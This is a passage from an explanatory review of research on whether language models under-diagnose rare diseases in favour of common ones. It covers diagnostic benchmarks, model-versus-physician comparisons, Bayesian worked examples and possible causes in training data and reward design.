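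The form of the input may also matter. RareArena's models read a narrative, whereas Jiang's received a bare list of codes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested RaDaR, a model they had trained partly on RareArena cases. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, its Recall@5 was 66.9% with the full patient record and 35.1% with coded findings alone. But on 75 RareBench cases, GPT-4 had a higher Recall@1 with a list of findings (52.0%) than with the record text (45.3%). The quality of the list probably explains the difference, since the RaDaR researchers attributed some of the errors from coded findings to inaccurate extraction and lost detail.

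RaDaR's developers also tested newer open models on RareArena. In the screening task, Recall@5 was 38.4% for gpt-oss-120b, 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 42.5% for RaDaR itself, all below the 56.9% that GPT-4o had scored earlier. These lower scores don't show that GPT-4o was the better model, because Chen and colleagues had changed the test. They used at most three cases per disease, which reduces the weight of frequently reported diseases, much as averaging per disease does. They also accepted a broader disease category as an answer only if it covered fewer than ten disorders.

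Published case reports can also contain clues to the diagnosis. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* (2026) notes that some patients in a similar collection had already been diagnosed when the report described them, so the collection may not be suitable for testing early diagnosis. Researchers can use a language model to remove these clues, but the rewriting may change the text's clinical meaning. Two physicians reviewed RareArena for leaked answers and faithfulness to the original reports, and judged its quality to be high.

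### Models and physicians on the same cases

A model with a low score might still do better than a doctor. *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 152 Chinese cases of 66 rare diseases, asking each model for five possible diagnoses per case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the correct disease in 78.9% of cases, compared with 26.3% for "human physicians".

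The physicians were in fact one kidney specialist. Ao and colleagues had recruited three, each with over 15 years of experience, but two withdrew because the cases were so complex. The one who finished received the same information as the models: the patient's history, examination findings and routine laboratory results, without genetic tests or biopsies. Many of the diseases were far from that doctor's field, including motor neurone disease and inflammation of the brain. The 78.9% also counts a correct answer anywhere on the list. Ao and colleagues give these figures for the first answer alone:

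| Model | Correct disease ranked first |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% |
| Gemini Advanced | 51.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.8% |

The comparison in RareBench is fairer, and the gap is much smaller. Chen and colleagues recruited 50 specialists from 23 Chinese hospitals, ten for each of the five departments that the 75 cases came from. The specialists and GPT-4 read the same record text. GPT-4 put the correct disease first in 45.3% of cases, compared with 40.7% for the specialists unaided and 44.7% when they could also use books and the web. GPT-4's advantage was larger across the first ten answers, which included the correct disease in 80.0% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the specialists with outside help.

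Less experienced doctors do much worse. In a randomised trial of RaDaR, Chen and colleagues gave physicians with a median of four years' experience five cases each from their own specialty. Without help, they got about 12% right. The group that could then search the internet got 28.0%, and the group that had both RaDaR and the internet got 49.4%.

Very experienced doctors can do better than any of these. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRare, which combines a language model with outside tools. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* (2026) describes a test in which DeepRare and five doctors with more than ten years in practice received the same data on 163 difficult cases. The doctors' first diagnosis was correct in 54.6% of cases (Recall@1), compared with 64.4% for DeepRare.

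Doctors' accuracy on rare cases ranges from about 12% to 55% in these studies, so a model's lead depends heavily on which doctors and cases the researchers choose. Doctors also can't use all their skills on a written case. They have to rely on what someone else wrote down, whereas the boy's doctor could ask what happens when he slows down.

In all four comparisons, every patient had a rare disease. The RareLens study was more realistic because it mixed 371 rare cases with 916 others. Chen and colleagues report that 23 unaided physicians, given the information available at a first visit, suspected a rare disease in only 36.9% of the patients who had one. RareLens, which combines the judgments of several models, flagged 78.4% of them.

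### What did the models name instead?

Recall@1 counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show which diagnosis a model gave when it was wrong. If a model misses McArdle disease, its answer could be growing pains, which would be a case of a common diagnosis crowding out a rare one, or it could be another rare muscle disease, which would not.

The prevalence results don't settle this, because the "less rare" diseases in Jiang's test are still mostly rare. Jiang and colleagues examined the 923 wrong first answers that one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave for ultra-rare cases. About 87% had no measurable relation to the true disease, while 7% were close enough that the same genetic test would probably have found the true disease. They didn't grade how common the wrong diseases were, which would have been difficult because their software matched each answer to the nearest name in a catalogue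 of inherited diseases, where a common condition may have no entry.

The instructions in a prompt can also hide the problem. Chen and colleagues began their RareBench prompts with "You are a specialist in the field of rare diseases." That could steer a model away from common diseases, so its scores may be a poor guide to what it would tell a family doctor who simply describes a boy with aching legs.

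One part of RareBench does include common diseases. It asks models to choose from 77 diseases for each of 527 hospital records, 60 from patients with rare diseases and 467 from patients with common diseases that cause similar symptoms. GPT-4's first choice was correct for 46.1% of the records. But Chen and colleagues give a single score for the whole set, which doesn't show whether GPT-4 was less accurate on the rare diseases. A model could name a common disease for all 60 rare-disease patients and still score as high as 89%.

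## Do models name a common disease when the findings point to a rare one?

Sometimes they do, but nobody seems to have measured how often across a wide range of rare diseases. In the most direct count, Wang and colleagues read the reasoning behind 55 wrong answers about one rare disease and found nine in which the model had noticed clues to that disease but still favoured a common one. Models also make the opposite mistake of overestimating the chance of a serious disease.

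### Nine of 55 wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested three general Chinese models and one medical model, Leftdoctor GPT. They used 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and windpipe. They rewrote the cases in language patients use. Each model ranked three possible diagnoses based on the medical history, then gave a final diagnosis after receiving further results.

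The table shows how many of the 28 cases of each disease the models got right:

| Model | COPD, first choice from history | COPD, final | Polychondritis, first choice from history | Polychondritis, in top three from history | Polychondritis, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 26 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 23 | 25 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

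Given only the history, the models left polychondritis off the list in 79 of 112 attempts. Some of those omissions may have been reasonable, since a history doesn't always contain enough to suggest a rare disease. But Kimi and Leftdoctor missed more than 70% of the cases even after they had the test results.

Two raters then sorted the 55 wrong final answers on polychondritis by type of error. Six answers had more than one type, which brings the total to 61:

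| Type of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Ignoring negative evidence, such as a test result that argues against a disease | 21 |
| Missing a decisive clue in the case description | 14 |
| Noticing a finding but attributing it to the wrong cause | 9 |
| Noticing clues to the rare disease but favouring a common one ("frequency-based matching bias") | 9 |
| Failing to connect findings from different organs | 8 |

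Frequency-based matching bias appeared in 16% of the wrong answers and 8% of all final answers on polychondritis. Kimi and Leftdoctor each made this error four times, Doubao once and DeepSeek never. For example, the label would fit a response that mentioned a patient's inflamed ears but still put asthma first. The article doesn't name the common diseases the models chose.

The true number could be higher than nine. A model that diagnoses an ordinary infection even though every test for infection was negative has also let a common disease displace a rare one, but the raters might have recorded this only as ignoring negative evidence. They also didn't classify the 88 wrong first choices that the models made from the history alone, and crowding out may be more frequent at that stage. The true number could also be lower, because the raters knew the correct diagnosis and didn't calculate whether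 the clues were strong enough to outweigh the base rates.

The gap between the two diseases is hard to interpret as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that polychondritis is a more complex diagnosis because it affects several organs, while COPD mainly affects the lungs. Because the study included only one common and one rare disease, it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. The researchers also ran each case only once per model.

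*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorts 928 wrong answers on difficult gastrointestinal cases into five types, such as missing knowledge and ignored clues, but none of these types shows whether the wrong answer was a more common disease.

### Hospital and general-practice records

Published case reports are tidier than ordinary medical records. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used software to search for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from a large database of hospital records. The software flagged 223 patients, and medical students confirmed a rare disease in 145 of them. Five open models then received a list of each patient's findings, about 128 on average, and had to name the ten most likely rare diseases.

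Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the recorded disease first only 20.3% of the time and included it among its ten answers 40.1% of the time. Mixtral, the weakest, ranked it first 6.8% of the time and included it 22.6% of the time.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor ranking rather than missing information, because patients usually had at least one finding that Orphanet lists for their disease. This is weak evidence, since a patient with 128 findings will match almost any disease on at least one of them, and the researchers note that a single finding can occur in more than 1,000 rare diseases. They also found that patients whose disease the models missed had fewer findings in common with its Orphanet profile. In many of these cases, the patient's findings may not have pointed clearly to the disease.

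It is also unclear whether the rare disease brought the patient to hospital. The students checked that each patient had the disease, but not whether it explained the current illness. Hospital notes include old diagnoses, so someone with a long-known rare blood disorder might have been admitted with pneumonia. A model that correctly diagnosed the pneumonia would score nothing.

These misses can't be examples of a common disease crowding out a rare one, because the models were only supposed to name rare diseases.

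In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 70 real outpatient records from two Chinese medical centres and asked for a diagnosis and treatment plan. In one patient with a fever, eight of the ten models missed scrub typhus, a bacterial infection spread by mites.

Fever has many common causes, so this could plausibly be a case of crowding out. But Li and colleagues don't report what the eight models diagnosed instead. Only three of the 70 records involved a rare disease, and the models failed on these in 18 of 30 attempts. GPT-4-turbo missed all three, while o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B missed one each. Scrub typhus is much more common in parts of southern China than in Europe, so a model needs the patient's location to estimate how likely it is.

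### The same cases in a different setting

An experiment in Tokyo gives clearer examples of common diseases displacing rare ones. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. The model received each patient's history and a written description of the scans, and gave three diagnoses. The researchers ran all the cases three times and changed only the instructions:

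| What the prompt said about the case | Correct disease first | Correct disease in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the setting | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| It is from a quiz that favours rare diseases and other unusual cases | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| The patient has come to a primary care clinic | 52.8% | 59.9% |

One patient had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection, linked to a contraceptive coil. Claude put actinomycosis first with the quiz prompt. With either of the other prompts, it listed pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis and colorectal cancer, all far more common. Another patient had a glomus tumour of the breast, which is very rare. Claude ranked it first when the prompt gave no setting, but with the primary care prompt it left the tumour out and included fibroadenoma and breast cancer among its three answers.

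Missing knowledge can't fully explain these two errors, because the same model named both diseases under a different prompt. But the lower score in primary care doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly. A doctor in a primary care clinic should expect more pelvic inflammatory disease than a doctor solving a quiz, just as the boy's chance of having McArdle disease depends on which clinic he visits. Claude reasoned badly only if the findings were strong enough to outweigh the change of setting, and Fukushima and colleagues didn't estimate their strength. They also ran each prompt only once, and the published cases may have been in the model's training data.

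### Overestimating serious diseases

A model that named McArdle disease for every boy with a second wind would never miss a case, but in the worked example it would be wrong about 93 boys in 100. Early evidence suggested that language models also tend to over-diagnose, at least when someone asks them about a particular disease.

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, asked GPT-4 how likely a named disease was before and after a test. They ran each case 100 times and compared the answers with those of 553 clinicians from an earlier survey. The table gives the median estimates beside ranges based on scientific evidence:

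| Disease | Before the test: evidence | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive test: evidence | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

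GPT-4's estimate was too high in six of the eight comparisons. It was much more accurate than the clinicians on breast cancer but just as inaccurate on the heart case. In the urinary case, the question described the patient as having an infection when she had only harmless bacteria in her urine. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4's answer did not reflect it.

None of these diseases is rare, and every question named the disease in advance. A model could overestimate the probability of any disease a doctor asks about and still omit rare ones from its diagnoses when nobody mentions them. The results show that GPT-4 often gave base rates too little weight in 2023, but not that it would name rare diseases too often in an open-ended diagnosis.

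In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British physicians' exam, asking each version every question three times. Only 46 of the 1,158 answers were wrong, and reviewers attributed 11 of those to availability bias, which they defined as overestimating a familiar diagnosis and neglecting base rates. The paper's example is a model that diagnoses breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile lump, although a harmless fibroadenoma is much more likely.

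That example involves over-calling a serious disease, but the same definition would also cover naming a familiar common disease instead of a rare one. The researchers don't report how many of the 11 errors went each way. All 11 came from repeated attempts at the same few questions, three for the faster version and two for the slower one.

A model can also be more cautious than doctors about a dangerous complication. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a model with intensive care specialists at predicting whether patients with a bleed around the brain would later lose blood flow to part of it. The model was less likely to give false reassurance, but only because it rated fewer patients as low risk overall. It was no better than the specialists at telling which patients would develop the complication.

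Patients may also push a model towards a rare disease. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests this with a simulated patient who suggests a rare disease after doing their own research, then objects to the model's reliance on common diagnoses, and finally cites outside support for the rare one. Another simulated patient accepts the assessment and asks only practical questions, which shows how much the list of diagnoses changes without pressure.

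### Why collections of rare cases can't detect crowding out

Every patient in RareArena and in most of RareBench has a rare disease. Such tests would not penalize a model that always named a rare disease, even though it would frighten people with ordinary complaints. As with the seven boys who had McArdle disease, the score also can't show whether it was reasonable to name a common disease. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) notes that decision-support systems for rare diseases also often exclude common conditions.

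A prompt that hints that the disease is rare could also hide some of the crowding out that would happen in a clinic. Chen and colleagues gave such a hint in RareBench, and Eiz AlDin and colleagues went further by asking only for rare diseases. The multiple-choice prompt in *DiagnosisArena* (2025), another benchmark, addresses the model as "an expert in the field of rare diseases", while the open-ended prompt calls it a medical expert. In the Tokyo experiment, telling the model to expect unusual cases raised its top-three score by about five percentage points.

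A test that includes common diseases as well as rare ones can count both missed rare diseases and false alarms. *MoBayes* (2026) reports separate scores for common and less common diseases, and GPT-5.4 on its own did worse on the rarest third of the 49 diseases tested. The collection behind *RareAlert* (2026) is much larger, with 38,737 rare cases and 119,929 others. But rare cases make up about a quarter of that collection, probably far more than in an ordinary clinic, so the balance between missed rare diseases and false alarms would be different there. The rare and common cases also differ in many ways besides rarity.

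### Pairs of nearly identical cases

Researchers can avoid that last problem by writing two versions of the same case that differ only in the decisive findings. If the correct diagnosis changes, the model's answer should change too.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 such pairs from a large set of diagnostic cases covering 49 diseases. They took a patient with one disease and used a language model to replace the findings that distinguish that disease from a close alternative, so that the alternative became the correct diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of those valid.

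The main measure is the "bias trap rate". Among pairs where a model diagnosed the original case correctly, it is the share in which the model repeated that diagnosis for the edited case. The rate was 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51.9% for GPT-5 and 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the pairs where GPT-5 got the original case right, it switched to the correct new diagnosis only 29% of the time and named a third disease 19% of the time.

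These failure rates are high, but they don't measure crowding out, because a model that sticks with the original diagnosis counts as trapped whether that disease is the more common or the less common of the two. Chen and colleagues report especially high trap rates involving pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and early HIV infection, which they attribute to overlap with common conditions such as flu and anxiety. That would fit crowding out. The original cases were also designed to be close calls, with almost equal probabilities for the correct disease and its main rival, and GPT-5 got only 54.3% of them right. The researchers acknowledge that all 49 diseases are common, so the effect in rare diseases remains untested.

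In *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 217 pairs of cases from maternal and child health. Three clinicians wrote every case by hand in the words of a patient or parent. Within each pair, they changed as few details as possible to alter the diagnosis. When the models got the original case right, GPT-5.4 failed on the edited one 25.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 25.8% of the time, and GLM-5, the weakest model, failed 50.4% of the time.

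Adewuyi and colleagues also call this a bias trap rate, but their formula counts any wrong answer to the edited case, including ones that don't repeat the original diagnosis. By that formula, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be about 71%. The newer models may well be better at this, although the cases are too different for a direct comparison. MamaBench doesn't label diseases by rarity either.

A test for crowding out would need to add rare diseases and stated base rates to these paired cases. The boy with aching legs could appear in four versions. In two, he sees a family doctor, where the odds favour growing pains by 1,000 to 1. In the other two, he visits a neuromuscular clinic, where the odds favour growing pains by 50 to 1. In each setting, one version mentions only the second wind and the other adds the dark urine. All four would state how common both diseases are among such patients.

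The next table uses the same illustrative likelihood ratios as before (80 and 8,000) and the same formula for a model that gives base rates too much weight (a = 1.5). It shows the probability of McArdle disease that different models would give:

| Version of the case | Correct answer | Too much weight on base rates | Ignores base rates | Doesn't know about dark urine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor, second wind | 7% | 0.3% | 99% | 7% |
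| Family doctor, second wind and dark urine | 89% | 20% | over 99.9% | 7% |
| Clinic, second wind | 62% | 18% | 99% | 62% |
| Clinic, second wind and dark urine | 99% | 96% | over 99.9% | 62% |

Growing pains should come first only in the top row. A model that over-weights base rates also puts it first in the next two rows, and a model that ignores them puts McArdle disease first even in the top row. The test can also distinguish over-weighting base rates from missing knowledge. When the boy tells his family doctor about the dark urine, a model that over-weights base rates still raises its estimate for McArdle disease from 0.3% to 20%, while a model that hasn't learned what dark urine indicates doesn't change its estimate.

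Specialists would have to agree on the likelihood ratios before seeing any answers, and use only cases in which the correct first diagnosis is the same across all plausible values. The cases should not include the ratios, because including them would turn the task into an arithmetic exercise. GPT-4 did well on the one arithmetic exercise in the study by Rodman and colleagues, where its median answer was the correct 2% and the clinicians' was 95%. But it was badly wrong about the patient with a possible heart problem.

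The model should rank the diseases and state a probability for each. Researchers can't simply use the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer because, as the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* puts it, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a suitable kind of score, which measures how much a model's confidence in a diagnosis changes after someone edits a finding. For paired cases, researchers could compare that change with the one Bayes' rule requires.

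Each version would need many runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question. An edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the boy's cross-country race to a football match, would also help. If that edit changes the model's probability of McArdle disease as much as the dark urine does, the model isn't responding to the medical evidence.

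## Why would a model lean towards common diseases?

The usual explanation is that most training text mentions common diseases more often than rare ones, and a model that learns to predict text picks up those frequencies. There is good evidence that models do better on topics people write about more. It is much less certain that this explains why they favour common diseases, partly because some rare diseases are written about far more than their patient numbers would suggest.

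### From word frequencies to a diagnosis

In the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. It gives every possible next word a probability, and the training program then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word.

The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose ten texts describe a child's aching legs in the same words, then nine name growing pains and one names McArdle disease. A model that assigns growing pains a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.33. At 99%, the penalty is 0.47, and at 50% it is 0.69.

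Adding detail to a description changes how often each diagnosis follows it. Among texts that mention both aching legs and dark urine after a race, McArdle disease might be the usual answer, and a model that has learned this pattern will rank it first. But if very few texts connect the disease with dark urine, the model may not learn the pattern and may fall back on growing pains, the usual answer for aching legs.

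The last step is choosing the words of the answer. If the model always picks the most probable word, it will answer "growing pains" every time, even if it gives that diagnosis a probability of only 60%. Jiang and colleagues ran their open models this way, a common choice because it makes results repeatable.

Next-word training doesn't automatically give base rates too much weight. A model that had learned its training text perfectly would combine a patient's findings with disease frequencies correctly, though the frequencies would be those in the text, not those among patients. The lean towards common diseases must therefore come from the text itself, incomplete learning or later stages of training.

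The style of a prompt might also matter. Published case reports tend to end with unusual diagnoses, while a parent's question on a web forum usually gets an ordinary answer. A model could learn to give rarer diagnoses when a prompt reads like a case report. That would fit the Tokyo experiment, in which Claude named more common diseases when told the patient was in primary care, but nobody seems to have tested the effect of style alone.

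### Frequency in text is not prevalence

People write about diseases for many reasons besides how common they are. McArdle disease is useful for teaching how muscles get their energy, so it appears in textbooks where growing pains would be irrelevant. Another equally rare disease might appear in only a few case reports.

The two measures are probably related, since doctors have more to report about a disease with more patients. In *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*, Shourick, Wack and Jannot (2021) investigated whether the number of publications on a disease could predict its prevalence class in Orphanet. But even if publication counts predicted prevalence well across thousands of diseases, they could be badly wrong for a famous one.

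Early research on how the frequency of information in training data affects accuracy dealt with general knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered factual questions better when more of their training documents covered the relevant facts. As Jiang and colleagues point out, this research defines "rare" by how often something appears in text, so it doesn't directly show what happens with diseases that few people have.

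Later studies compared medical text with real populations. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) examined how online text links diseases with race and gender, and compared those links with GPT-4's output and US prevalence. Cross-Care, a benchmark from the same year, made a similar comparison. Both studied which patients a model associates with a disease, not whether it ranks common diseases above rare ones. *Seeds of Stereotypes* also notes that developers rarely disclose their training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to count what the data contains.

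### A diagnosis from counts alone

A few developers publish their training text. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used two such collections to test how well simple counting could answer exam questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis.

The Frequency-Based Probabilistic Ranker first uses GPT-4o to pick out five clinical findings from each question. A search tool then counts how often each possible diagnosis appears in the text, and how often it appears within 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each finding. The ranker combines these counts using naive Bayes, which is Bayes' rule with the simplifying assumption that findings occur independently within each disease.

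Write C(d) for the number of mentions of disease d, and C(d, x) for the number of times it appears near finding x. With N tokens in the collection, the ranker estimates the prior as C(d)/N and the probability of each finding as C(d, x)/C(d). Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of all k findings, and dropping N because it is the same for every disease, gives:

score(d) = C(d, x₁) × C(d, x₂) × … × C(d, xₖ) / C(d)^(k − 1)

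Jia and colleagues add 0.001 to every count so that a single zero doesn't eliminate a disease. They also take logarithms, which doesn't change the ranking.

The boy's case shows how this can go wrong. The counts in the next table are invented, and so is the third disease. It is exactly as prevalent as McArdle disease and causes the same findings, but hardly anyone has written about it. The scores leave out the added 0.001.

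| | Growing pains | McArdle disease | Obscure disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Near "leg pain" | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Near "second wind" | 500 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Near "dark urine" | 200 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Score for leg pain and second wind | 100 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Score for all three findings | 0.2 | 160 | 0.16 |

These counts imply the same likelihood ratios as the original worked example, 80 for the second wind and 8,000 once the dark urine is added. Only the prior is wrong, because cases of growing pains outnumber cases of McArdle disease by 1,000 to 1 among patients but by only 10 to 1 in this text.

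If the doctor is choosing between growing pains and McArdle disease, the ranker overestimates McArdle disease because it is famous. Based on the second wind alone, it gives McArdle disease a probability of 89%, when the correct figure is 7%. If the choice is between growing pains and the obscure disease, the ranker puts growing pains first even with all three findings, because it gives the obscure disease 44% instead of 89%.

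Missing text can distort the scores even more. If the two mentions of the obscure disease near "dark urine" were missing, the added 0.001 would replace them, and growing pains would score about 2,500 times as high as the obscure disease.

### Frequent mentions don't guarantee first place

One of the real exam questions describes a 35-year-old woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that gets worse after exercise. The correct answer is myasthenia gravis, a rare disease in which the muscles tire quickly. The text collection mentions multiple sclerosis about 1.5 million times, nearly nine times as often as myasthenia gravis, but the ranker placed myasthenia gravis first among the five options and multiple sclerosis last.

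The ranker uses the share of a disease's mentions that occur near a finding. "Double vision" appears near multiple sclerosis 10,611 times and near myasthenia gravis only 5,363 times, but those are 0.7% of the mentions of multiple sclerosis and 3.1% of the mentions of myasthenia gravis. For "drooping eyelid", the share is almost 50 times as high for myasthenia gravis as for multiple sclerosis.

Another question shows how treating findings as independent can distort the ranking. A five-year-old girl has early puberty, a mass on an ovary and a raised oestrogen level. The correct answer is a granulosa cell tumour, but the ranker put it third, behind congenital adrenal hyperplasia and McCune-Albright syndrome. Three of the five findings it used were excessive hair growth, armpit hair and pubic hair, so it probably counted much the same clue three times.

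### How closely did the counts match the models?

Jia and colleagues compared the ranker with OLMo Instruct 7B and LLaMA 65B. OLMo's training text, Dolma, is public, and LLaMA's has an open reproduction called RedPajama. They used 719 questions with five options each, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Text collection | Ranker's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Questions with the same answer from both |
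|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (OLMo) | 46.7% | 44.1% | 38.3% |
| RedPajama (LLaMA) | 44.5% | 47.0% | 34.5% |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. On 639 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the ranker again came close to OLMo, answering 52.7% correctly compared with OLMo's 54.9%.

The models usually gave different answers from the ranker, which suggests they were not just counting as it does. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the ranker's agreement with OLMo was 0.23 and with LLaMA 0.19. The ranker and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Only the ranker was right on 21.9%, and only OLMo on 19.3%.

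Co-occurrence counts are enough to match these models' scores, but the models seem to arrive at their answers in some other way. One difference is that the ranker matches exact wording, while a language model can often connect different wordings of the same symptom without being given synonyms. In a question about dangerously high blood pressure, the ranker put the correct answer fourth because "throbbing headache" never appeared near that diagnosis in the text. Adding three synonyms moved the correct answer to first.

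Models may also pick up cues from the way exam questions are written. Jia and colleagues cite a test about an invented organ, which no one could have answered from medical knowledge. Language models scored 64% on it and physicians scored 27%.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare diseases in particular. Jia and colleagues didn't sort the questions by prevalence, and because the questions were multiple-choice, neither the ranker nor the models could leave the correct disease off the list. Both models were also much weaker than the best available, as the researchers acknowledge.

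### Is it rarity or lack of exposure?

If a model's accuracy depends on how much has been written about a disease, it should do well on a famous ultra-rare disease and badly on an obscure but more common one. The RareArena results that Jiang and colleagues describe seem to support this, since accuracy followed the number of PubMed mentions rather than prevalence.

That is a correlation, and heavily studied diseases may be easier to diagnose for other reasons. Researchers have had more time to work out which findings are typical, and case reports may describe those findings more clearly. GPT-4o's accuracy also varied by specialty. Chen and colleagues report that it got 48.5% of systemic and rheumatological diseases right in RareArena's screening task, well above its overall score on that task.

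Jiang and colleagues found that models were less accurate on rarer diseases, and they tried to check whether exposure during training could explain this. They couldn't measure how often each disease appeared in the models' training text, so they used the number of cases of each disease in their own collection, the Phenopacket Store, as a substitute.

First, they grouped diseases that had the same number of cases and compared the less rare diseases with the ultra-rare ones inside each group. If the case count captured exposure well, and exposure explained the whole gap in accuracy, the gap should have disappeared. Averaged over diseases, it fell only from 0.159 to 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1, so about 95% of it remained.

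They then paired each less rare disease with an ultra-rare one that had a similar number of cases. The gap was 0.169, slightly larger than before, but 13 pairs were too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.12. The gap was positive for all seven models in both checks.

These results are strong evidence against the exposure explanation only if case counts measure exposure well, and they may not. One contributor account curated 98.7% of the records in the Phenopacket Store, so case counts depend partly on what that contributor chose to enter. A disease could have three cases there and still appear on thousands of web pages. Adjusting for a poor measure of exposure would leave most of the gap in place even if exposure were the whole cause. Jiang and colleagues claim only that their checks put bounds on the exposure explanation, and even that claim may be too strong.

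They also argue that the models failed to use the evidence they were given, because a phenotype ranker did much better on the same findings. This shows that the findings were informative, but it doesn't rule out that the models had seen too little about rare diseases in training. The ranker can look up dark urine in a disease profile, whereas a model can use that finding only if it has learned what it means.

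A better test would be to count how often Dolma mentions each rare disease, using the same tools as Jia and colleagues, and then compare OLMo's accuracy on diseases with similar counts but different prevalence. No published study seems to have done this.

### Adding examples of rare diseases

Changing a model's training data gives stronger evidence than comparing diseases that differ in many ways. Chen and colleagues did this with RaDaR, their rare-disease model, which they trained on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones written by other language models. When they varied the synthetic data, they found that it helped with the less common rare diseases, and that larger amounts helped more across the range they tried.

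RaDaR's advantage over other open models was also largest for the rarest diseases. In RareArena's screening task, it beat the next-best model by 6.9 percentage points on diseases that affect about one person in a million, but by only 1.1 points on those that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000. This comparison is less direct, because RaDaR differs from the other models in more than its exposure to rare diseases.

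The synthetic-data experiments are the best evidence here that exposure causes at least part of the problem. But they don't show whether the extra cases taught the model new facts about rare diseases or just made it more likely to name them. Either change would raise its score on RareArena, but naming them more often would also lead to unnecessary tests for more boys with growing pains.

Missing facts may not be the whole problem, either. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) had language models describe the findings of rare diseases. A phenotype ranker using these descriptions ranked diseases nearly as well as it did with expert-curated profiles, so models seem to have learned quite a lot about what rare diseases look like. They may have difficulty using this knowledge because reference texts usually start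 with a disease and list its symptoms, whereas diagnosis starts with the symptoms. This is a conjecture, and case reports do give models some practice in reasoning from symptoms to disease.

### Rewards for a single confident answer

After learning to predict text, most models go through further training, often with rewards for correct answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring answers only as right or wrong encourages guessing, because a model gets no credit for expressing uncertainty.

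Suppose a model earns 1 point for the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. For the boy with only a second wind, naming growing pains earns 0.93 points on average. Also recommending a blood test for McArdle disease earns nothing extra, so this training doesn't reward the model for mentioning the disease, even though a 7% chance is high enough to justify the test.

The same reward gives no reason to rank growing pains first once the boy mentions dark urine. McArdle disease is then 89% likely, so naming it earns 0.89 points on average, compared with 0.11 for growing pains. Rewards for a single answer could still favour common diseases if the training questions contained unusually few rare ones, because a model would learn that the common disease is usually the right answer. If the questions contained many rare diseases, it would learn to favour those instead.

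Hu and colleagues cite evidence that right-or-wrong rewards make models' confidence less accurate in general. The idea that this causes models to miss rare diseases is still a conjecture.

### A preference for typical answers

Hu and colleagues use the term "distributional miscalibration" for a model that concentrates on a few typical answers when a wider range would be valid. They cite research in which each stage of training after text prediction made models' outputs less varied, and note that larger models sometimes produce less varied outputs than smaller ones. Their examples include stories, recommendations and opinions, which have no single correct answer.

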